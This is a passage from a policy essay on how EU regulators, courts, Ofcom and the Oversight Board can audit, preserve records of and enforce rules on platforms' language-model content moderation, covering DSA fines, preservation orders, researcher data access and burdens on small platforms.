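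If the support forum's platform has no duty to disclose that a supplier's new safety filter blocked posts, it can restore the posts of users who complain without mentioning the filter, so other users never learn that the same fault removed theirs. If it has no duty to correct the fault, it can report it accurately every year and leave it in place. Without a sanction, it can ignore both duties. The dispute bodies in HateAid's study had no power to act when a platform ignored their decisions.

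### The DSA's powers, from recommendation to fine

If a yearly audit ends in any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend measures and a timetable. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the DSA, the platform has one month to adopt an implementation report, which must also describe any alternatives to the measures the platform rejects. At this stage, the platform mainly has to disclose what it will do. If it refuses to correct a fault, the European Commission has to use its own powers.

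| Power | What the Commission can do | Maximum cost of defying it |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 67) | Question the platform, its auditor or any other business that may know about a suspected breach | 1% of yearly turnover for misleading answers or for ignoring a formal decision, plus daily penalties |
| Inspection (Article 69) | Enter premises, copy records, question staff and demand explanations of algorithms | 1%, plus daily penalties |
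| Order to preserve documents (Article 72) | Oblige the platform to keep what the Commission needs to assess compliance | 1% |
| Interim measures (Article 70) | Order urgent action when users risk serious damage | 6%, plus daily penalties |
| Non-compliance decision (Articles 73 and 74) | Establish a breach, order the platform to end it and impose a fine | 6% for the breach, plus daily penalties if it continues |

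Before issuing a non-compliance decision, the Commission must send the platform its preliminary findings and give it at least 14 days to reply. Preliminary findings are therefore accusations, and the Commission may still drop them.

For a platform with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million for a breach and €100 million for defying a preservation order. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day. A platform whose logs would prove a serious breach might therefore prefer to lose them and risk the smaller fine. The Commission could still prove the breach from other evidence and fine the platform for both, but there may be little other evidence if the model no longer exists.

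The DSA also requires an audit of some corrections. A platform that breaches one of the special duties of very large platforms, such as risk assessment, must draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of the remedy. This rule does not cover the duties to give reasons and handle complaints, which are in another part of the law. If a platform breaches those duties, the Commission can order it to correct the breach and describe what it has done, but the law does not automatically require a new audit. With a language model, a correction that works at first may fail after the next change of model.

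### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. X had sold blue checkmarks that users could mistake for proof of identity, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to remedy its breaches. X also asked the EU's General Court to annul the December decision, so the plan can go ahead while the fine is still in dispute. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in that challenge.

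A case against Meta is closer to everyday moderation. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that users of Facebook and Instagram lacked adequate ways to appeal when Meta removed their content or suspended their accounts. Meta rejected the accusation and said it had already changed its appeals process, according to Belga's *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching EU digital rules*. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

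Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. People who challenge a removal or demotion will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The user from the train example could then explain that the slur was a quotation and attach a screenshot of the conversation. This helps only if the person or model deciding the complaint considers the new information, which an auditor can test with sample complaints.

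The Commission can accept a platform's commitments to correct a problem without proving a breach or imposing a fine. It can reopen the case if the platform breaks its commitments, if the Commission's decision was based on misleading information or if the facts change materially. A new moderation model could arguably count as a material change if it alters how the platform handles complaints.

The X and Meta cases were not based on missing version records or false claims about automation. The closest published finding comes from an audit of X by FTI, its first auditor. Albert reports that FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the documents behind its risk assessments, because it could not verify that X had retained or even created them. X also told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed but did not provide it. This is evidence of poor access to records, but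 it does not prove that X destroyed any.

HateAid found that TikTok had answered many complaints after exactly 30 minutes, which is enough evidence to justify an information request about automation. The Commission could ask TikTok for a log of those complaints showing when a reviewer opened each one and what the reviewer decided. If TikTok had used only software to decide them, it would have breached Article 20 of the Digital Services Act and could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If it supplied a misleading log, it could face another fine of up to 1%.

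### Preserving the evidence before the model disappears

The Commission has used preservation orders before it was ready to accuse a platform of a particular breach. On 17 January 2025, it ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of the year, unless the investigation ended sooner. It also gave X until 15 February to hand over documents about recent changes, according to EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*.

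In January 2026, after users had generated sexualised images of women and children with X's chatbot Grok, the Commission extended the order, requiring X to keep all documents relating to Grok until the end of 2026. Reuters' *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents* quotes a Commission spokesperson summarising the message to X as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them". The Commission then opened a new formal investigation on 26 January, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

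TikTok received a preservation order on 5 December 2024, before the Commission opened a case on election risks. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, the Commission could later demand the documents TikTok had kept under that order, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing such a case.

Facchini's experiments suggest that a model may disappear long before a case ends. The Commission fined X two years after opening its investigation, and accepted commitments in the Meta case 31 months after opening it. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, or later if its investigation restarts that period. But very large platforms have to keep the documents supporting a risk assessment for only three years, so a platform could lawfully delete them while it could still be fined.

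Suppose the Commission asks about the removed train comment a year after the removal. The supplier has retired the model, and tests of the current system would not reliably show how the old one behaved. If the Commission had issued a preservation order in April, the platform would still have the records needed to reconstruct the decision and find similar decisions.

Even that order might not preserve the model, because Article 72 mentions a duty to preserve documents only for the platform, and the weights may belong to a supplier. The Commission can question or inspect a supplier that may know about the suspected breach, but it has no equally clear power to order the supplier to keep a model it plans to retire. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending preservation orders to every business the Commission can already question.

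Until then, an order about moderation should go beyond a general promise not to delete files and name the version register, the decision records, the full prompts and any messages from the supplier about changes. If the system will soon be retired, the platform should also run its reference set through it several times and keep the outputs. The Commission could then compare the old decisions with those of any later system, although it could not test new questions on the old model.

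### Researchers' access to data

Researchers can look for faults that no regulator has thought to investigate. To obtain non-public data under Article 40, they apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok and X. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. A researcher could therefore request data to study whether a moderation model endangers free expression by wrongly removing posts in Polish, but not to settle one user's dispute.

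The regulator decides what the platform has to provide. Within 15 days, the platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

A platform that rents its model often does not have the weights or the supplier's filter logs, so it cannot give them to researchers. It could instead offer its prompts, version register and decision records, and a closed environment for submitting test posts. Researchers could then measure errors and unequal treatment, though they might not learn why the supplier's model had changed.

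These rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Earlier that month, the Commission had taken the preliminary view that Meta's and TikTok's burdensome procedures for accessing public data often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. By then, the Commission had made preliminary findings on data access against four platforms.

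Incomplete data can make a moderation system look much better than it is. Suppose a platform removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and restored 60 of those after complaints. If researchers receive only the 940 posts that are still down, they will find 40 mistakes and calculate an error rate of 4.3% instead of 10%. They need the original decisions as well as the current status of each post.

### A court orders an explanation

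Individual users can go to court without waiting for the Commission. In 2023, X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, making it harder for others to find. Automated moderation had wrongly linked a post to child sexual exploitation when the post was about an EU proposal to combat it. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X in two cases. It found that X had breached the DSA by failing to explain the restriction properly and by making it too hard to reach a person.

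The other judgment applied the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The court ordered X to give Mekić meaningful information about the logic behind the restriction, with a daily penalty for delay. That information goes beyond the justification the DSA requires in a statement of reasons.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit scoring. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data in a form the person can understand, so providing a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

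If a language model restricted a post, the platform would have to explain what the system received, which policy and cut-offs applied, and how these led to the restriction. Asking the current model why it might have restricted the post would not meet that standard, because its answer would not describe the procedure the platform applied. A court can order the platform to explain the decision, but the platform can do so truthfully only if it kept records of how the decision was made.

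Lawsuits by users have limits. The GDPR's special rule on automated decisions may not apply if a person made a real decision, so a platform might point to a reviewer who merely approved the model's label. The court would then need evidence of what the reviewer saw and did. Users also need time and money to sue, although they can ask a non-profit organisation to exercise their DSA rights for them. Even then, a judgment about one account may not show how many other accounts the same fault affected.

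### Ofcom and the Oversight Board

The UK's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom strong powers to examine moderation systems. Ofcom can require a company to provide information, run tests and show its algorithms in operation. It can also appoint an expert, called a "skilled person" in the Act, to report on a company at that company's expense. Ofcom therefore has more influence over who examines a system than the Commission has over the yearly audit under the DSA, because the platform chooses that auditor.

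Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It does not decide individual users' complaints about posts, so a user who wants a removed comment restored has to go to the platform or a court. Enforcement abroad can be difficult. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the US message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to provide its illegal-content risk assessment and information about its revenue. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court to challenge its authority.

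The Oversight Board has less power but sees Meta's new technology more closely. Meta must follow its decisions on individual posts but not its broader recommendations. In its October 2026 call for comments, the Board asks about testing and auditing, and also about how moderation by language models compares with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, how well such systems handle images, video and less-resourced languages, and what to tell users about them.

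The Board's access to Meta's system is confidential, so outsiders will need the test methods and error rates to check any conclusion that the system works well. Aswad and colleagues themselves called for regular audits "based on actual performance" and for published results that cover different cultures and conflict zones. The Board could set an example by publishing the tests it used, even if it must withhold some posts.

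### Compelled disclosure and free speech

A law that requires a platform to report on moderation can also force it to express an opinion. In 2022, California passed a law requiring large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a US federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them, though companies still had to publish their terms of service.

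Opponents of such laws argue that the state should not make a company announce its position on whether a post is "extremist", because that judgement is contested. They also argue that an official who receives the reports can press the company to remove lawful posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' selection of posts for their feeds as expression. It also told lower courts to examine whether duties to explain individual removals would burden that expression too heavily.

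These objections are much weaker against a version register. A company can record the fact that it changed a prompt on 3 March without endorsing any of the state's definitions. Error rates can likewise be measured against the platform's own policy. If an auditor sees the records in confidence, the company also makes no public statement. Public figures for politically contested categories remain open to the objection, because even accurate numbers can be used to apply pressure.

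US constitutional law does not govern what the EU may require in Europe, but the DSA must also respect freedom of expression. Users have an interest in speaking, as platforms do, and a rule that helps someone restore a wrongly removed post may protect that person's expression while slightly burdening the platform's.

### Burdens on small platforms

The cost of an audit does not fall in proportion to a platform's size. In the earlier example, an auditor needed about 900 removals to estimate an error rate of 2.4% to within one percentage point. For a small platform, the formula is:

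adjusted sample = 900 ÷ [1 + (900 − 1) ÷ number of removals]

A platform with 10,000 removals a year would still need a sample of about 826. One with 1,000 removals would need 474, nearly half of them. If three people each spent two minutes on each sampled post, the smaller platform would need about 47 hours of work to produce a single figure. A volunteer forum could reasonably object to doing this every year, especially in several languages.

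This is a good argument for limiting compulsory yearly audits to very large platforms, as the DSA does, but a weaker one against keeping records. A forum can save each new version of its prompt and automatically store the model name, input and output for each removal. It could then use these records to answer complaints, and a regulator could examine them if a serious problem emerged. The Commission must review the DSA's effects on small companies, and that review should compare the cost of audits with the cost of keeping records.

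### Political pressure

Some critics fear that regulators will use risk-reduction duties to suppress lawful opinions. The DSA gives them some reason for concern. During a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require very large platforms to take measures, such as changing their moderation processes. These measures can last three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. The Commission must publish its decision, and the platform chooses the specific measures.

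A platform can change a prompt within minutes, so its version register should record any such decision as the reason for the change. An auditor can then compare how the system treated political opinions before and after the change, and check whether the platform restored the old prompt when the crisis ended. The register should also include informal requests from officials, because the Commission has no duty to publish them.

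*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes intense pressure from the US administration on regulators to scale back enforcement. The Justice Department supports X publicly, and X can challenge its fine in court, so judges can assess the arguments openly. Pressure that leads the Commission never to open a case is harder to detect. National courts and independent researchers can help because they can act without the Commission's approval, although a national court is not allowed to contradict a Commission decision on the same matter.

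### Compliance on paper

A platform can produce every report on time and still leave users exposed to the same problem. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk reports, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that, a month earlier, the Commission had accused TikTok of naming some risks of its recommender system without analysing them properly. Both companies can still contest the findings.

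Platforms can also leave a system out of their reports. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of its three yearly reports, although it had built Grok into the service. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The DSA expressly includes moderation systems in the risk assessment, so a platform would find it harder to justify omitting its moderation model. But it could still describe the model too vaguely for anyone to tell when it had changed.

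According to Albert, auditors in at least three first-round audits recommended clearer internal policies on when a new function requires a risk assessment before launch, but did not say whether a particular launch should have triggered one. An auditor reviewing moderation could name a specific event, such as the switch to a new language model on 18 May, and ask for the tests the platform ran beforehand.

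A company's records can help a regulator prove a breach. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and a company's own reports may show that it knew of a risk for years. To get the problem corrected, the Commission should demand a measurable result as well as a new procedure. For example, if a model keeps removing posts that quote slurs to condemn them, the Commission could require the platform to reduce such mistakes to below 3% on posts the model has not seen before, and to repeat the test whenever the model changes.
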